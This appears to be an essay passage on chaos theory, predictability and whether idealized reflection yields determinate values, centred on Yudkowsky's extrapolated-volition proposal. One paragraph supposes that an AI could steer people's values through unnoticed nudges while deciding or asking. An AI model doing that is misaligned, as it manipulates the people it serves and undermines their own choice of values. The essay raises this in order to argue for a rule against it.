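Caprara and Vulpiani (2016), in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*, point out that λ is a property of the system and does not depend on how well anyone measures the system. An observer can therefore extend the horizon only by reducing δ or accepting a larger Δ.

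If errors double at each step, λ is ln 2. With a tolerance of 0.1 and an initial error of 0.001, the forecast lasts 6.6 steps. Making the initial measurement 1,000 times more precise extends this to 16.6 steps, because ln 1,000 / ln 2 is about 10. If each step were a year of reflection, extending the forecast from about 7 years to about 66 would require a measurement 10¹⁸ times more precise.

*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a convention that forecasts are meaningful for at most two or three times 1/λ, which is three or four steps here. Errors grow by a factor of 7 to 20 in that time, so this limit is too short for an observer whose initial error is far below the tolerance.

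| Cause | Does a fully specified reflection have one outcome? | What a thousandfold better measurement buys | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance alone | Yes, if the rule is deterministic | Forecasts about a thousand times more precise | Studying the update rule |
| Noise | No, only a range of outcomes with probabilities | Little, once chance outweighs the initial error | Removing the chance events |
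| Exponential sensitivity | Yes, if the rule is deterministic | About ten more steps, if errors double | Forecasting only probabilities |

Caprara and Vulpiani stress that a deterministic system need not be predictable. Someone's idealized values could therefore be definite even if nobody could ever discover them.

Noise and sensitivity can also occur together. Suppose that at each step errors double and a chance disturbance adds up to one millionth. The disturbances alone can produce an error of 0.1 within 17 steps, even if the observer measured the starting state exactly. Yudkowsky expects a limit of this kind, writing that quantum events would prevent a perfect simulation of people regardless of computing power, unless they became computer programs running on hardware isolated from the outside world.

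A machine that simulated someone's reflection could fix the chance events in advance, but whoever fixed them might also be picking the outcome. Yudkowsky jokes that he would roll thirteen dice to choose his AI's random seeds.

### When the formula applies

The horizon formula requires a metric because Δ and δ are distances. It also requires a continuous state so that δ can be made arbitrarily small. Replacing the metric with its square root halves both λ and ln(Δ/δ), so the horizon stays the same, but a thousandfold reduction in δ becomes only about a 32-fold reduction.

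Even where both conditions hold, *Predictability* calls the formula "too naive" for any realistic system, because actual errors have a finite size and grow at varying rates. The uneven version of the doubling map stretches gaps by a factor of 1.5 in one region and 3 in the other. At the average growth rate, an error takes 7.2 steps to grow a hundredfold, but it takes 11.4 steps if the trajectory stays in the first region and 4.2 if it stays in the second.

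The formula also fails for sensitive systems in which errors don't grow exponentially, such as the two clocks, or the points in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chaos* that circle a centre at different speeds. For these, measuring a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast last a thousand times longer.

If reflection is sensitive only at the boundaries between attractors, measuring people's values a thousand times more precisely leaves about a thousand times fewer people whose endpoint is in doubt. The experiments on language models fit this pattern better than one in which small differences double steadily.

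### What an AI should do when it cannot predict

Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition includes rules for cases with too much spread, his term for unpredictability. Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the chaos grows too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely".

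He also wants spread to count more against acting than against preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the essay, he has doubts about building this rule in from the start.

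The advice not to guess is sound whatever makes the AI's forecast bad, but the cause affects what the AI should do next. Calling a programmer is useful if the AI lacks information that someone could supply. If the cause is noise, studying people's present state further won't settle the matter, and the AI can only wait until they decide or look for an action that is acceptable across the whole range of outcomes. Yudkowsky favours such actions, at least for emergencies.

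If reflection were sensitive, an AI that delayed a decision or asked people about it would disturb them slightly, and that disturbance might determine which values they end up with. Caprara and Vulpiani quote John von Neumann's hope that computers would let people predict the stable parts of the atmosphere and control the unstable ones. They say he was wrong because he did not know about chaos. Still, within the prediction horizon, an AI might be able to choose people's values through nudges that nobody noticed. Leaving options open would therefore also require a rule against selecting nudges for their effect on people's values. Yudkowsky goes some way towards such a rule, since he thinks the system should not argue with humanity or even display its reasoning.

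Forecasts about a population may be accurate even when forecasts about individuals fail. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Such confidence is plausible if people reflect independently. If each of 10,000 people has an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agree will fall between 79% and 81% about 99% of the time.

Even when individual outcomes are chaotic, their overall distribution can be predictable. Caprara and Vulpiani show that under the doubling map, starting points from even a small interval soon spread evenly between 0 and 1. An observer can then predict that about half will be above ½ without knowing which ones. But in the experiments by Macy and colleagues, a few early answers seem to have influenced whole groups, so the proportions themselves varied from one group to another. Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate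 people who have grown up together, so his forecasts would have to account for this kind of influence.

### Does either endpoint speak for the person?

Suppose someone could forecast the outcome after all. A woman reflects under excellent conditions and concludes that she must give away nearly everything she earns. If her bus had been two minutes late on the first morning, the same process would have led her to put her family first. In both cases she ends up knowing all the relevant facts and endorsing how she reached her view. It isn't clear that either idealized self speaks for her as she is now.

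Even if reflection is deterministic, a person's exact present state leads to a single set of values only once the procedure is fully specified. An ideal procedure leaves out details such as timing, so someone has to fill them in, and whoever does so picks the result. The person's state also changes from moment to moment. If she is sensitive enough, starting the procedure at noon and at five past could lead to opposite values. It would then be true at noon that she should give nearly everything away and false five minutes later, although nothing she cares about had changed.

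The philosopher who guessed that individual deliberators are fairly sensitive to their initial conditions has a more general argument. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has a single goal written in its memory. We could make the robot better informed while keeping its goal fixed, but we could also read the goal directly, without idealizing anything. People have no such goal written down. They have a tangle of desires, principles and habits, and idealization is supposed to turn it into something coherent. He considers three things that might make one way of doing this the correct one, and finds problems with each:

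- **The facts.** Full information does not determine how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition, and the order in which someone learns the facts may affect where she ends up.
- **Her present attitudes.** She may be torn about how to reflect, and her choice of procedure may depend on the weather or her breakfast. This option also leaves no room for her to be mistaken about which procedure to trust.
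- **Her idealized attitudes.** We would need to know which idealization to consult, which was the original question. It isn't enough that an idealized self endorses the process that created her, because a brainwashed person may endorse the brainwashing.

He concludes that there may be no privileged answer and that people must partly create their values by choosing them. They can treat their idealized selves as advisers and trust some more than others. He thinks this freedom remains even if every idealization leads to the same self, because a person can still reject that self.

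The argument seems right about idealized values, even though it would be wrong about many actual values that have trivial origins. A man may have met his wife only because he missed a train, but he already loves her, and the missed train gives him no reason to love her less. The woman, by contrast, does not yet hold either set of values. Her only reason to adopt either set is that ideal reflection would produce it, and equally good reflection would produce the opposite set.

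If something as trivial as breakfast can change the outcome of years of reflection, it can also change which values someone chooses. But someone who chooses her values isn't claiming to have discovered what they already were, so the fact that she might have chosen differently does not show that she made a mistake.

### Three ways to respond to divergence

One response is to act only on what the different outcomes of reflection share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, recommends this for disagreements between people. If nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips but people would disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If the AI finds no agreement anywhere, its designers have probably defined extrapolation in a silly way and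 should rethink it.

Arbital also discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could work out what she would request after learning that her preferences are circular. If her answer varied wildly with how it explained this to her, the AI could fall back on something simpler, such as letting her pick her own topping.

This response works well when the outcomes have a lot in common. The philosopher grants that they may, since hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. But complete agreement becomes rarer as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose each outcome independently has a 90% chance of giving the usual verdict on any question. Two outcomes will agree on 82% of questions, ten will all agree on 35%, and fifty on about 0.5%. An AI could require a large majority instead of unanimity, but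 someone would have to choose the threshold. The shared part also doesn't help the woman decide what to do with her salary, because she has to spend it, save it or give it away even if the outcomes disagree about which.

Another response is to treat all the outcomes as equally permissible. Yudkowsky would accept different endpoints from different initial definitions of volition, provided that humanity ends up somewhere nice. This is reasonable for someone who has no firm view yet and would be content with any of the outcomes. It is less attractive to someone with strong convictions, who could lose something she cares about because of a late bus. The woman might also come to regard keeping her money as a grave wrong in one case, and neglecting her family as a grave wrong in the other. Calling both outcomes permissible would then contradict both of her idealized selves.

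The remaining response is to hold that there is an independent moral truth, so that at least one of two contradictory endpoints is an error. This explains why divergence seems troubling, but it abandons the view that idealized attitudes make things valuable. Reflection becomes a way of detecting moral truth, and if a trivial disturbance can reverse its conclusion on a question, we should not trust it on that question. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that a grand unifying moral theory exists. He adds that if some moral argument is so compelling that every open-minded person must accept it, his procedure would find it. He may be right about that, but a moral truth could exist without being so compelling, and sensitive reflection might then miss it.

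### Divergence without chaos

The problem of authority arises whenever something trivial determines which of two very different outlooks a person ends up with. A coin toss during reflection could do this, and so could swapping two books on her reading list or a slight nudge when two theories seem equally good to her. None of these requires a positive Lyapunov exponent, or small differences that grow from every starting point, so the problem can arise without chaos in the strict sense.

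Strict chaos is not sufficient either, because someone's reflection could wander chaotically among outlooks that differ only on minor points. If the outlooks were very different, the lack of an endpoint would be a further problem. For example, someone whose degree of belief in a judgment starts at 0.2001 and follows the doubling map rejects the judgment after five steps and accepts it after six. Her idealized values would then depend on when the procedure stopped.

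The more of a person's values trivial causes could change, the more of her outlook the argument threatens. If she is near a boundary only on how much to give away, her idealized self may have no authority on that question. She could still defer to that self about honesty or cruelty if every version of her reflection led to the same view of them.
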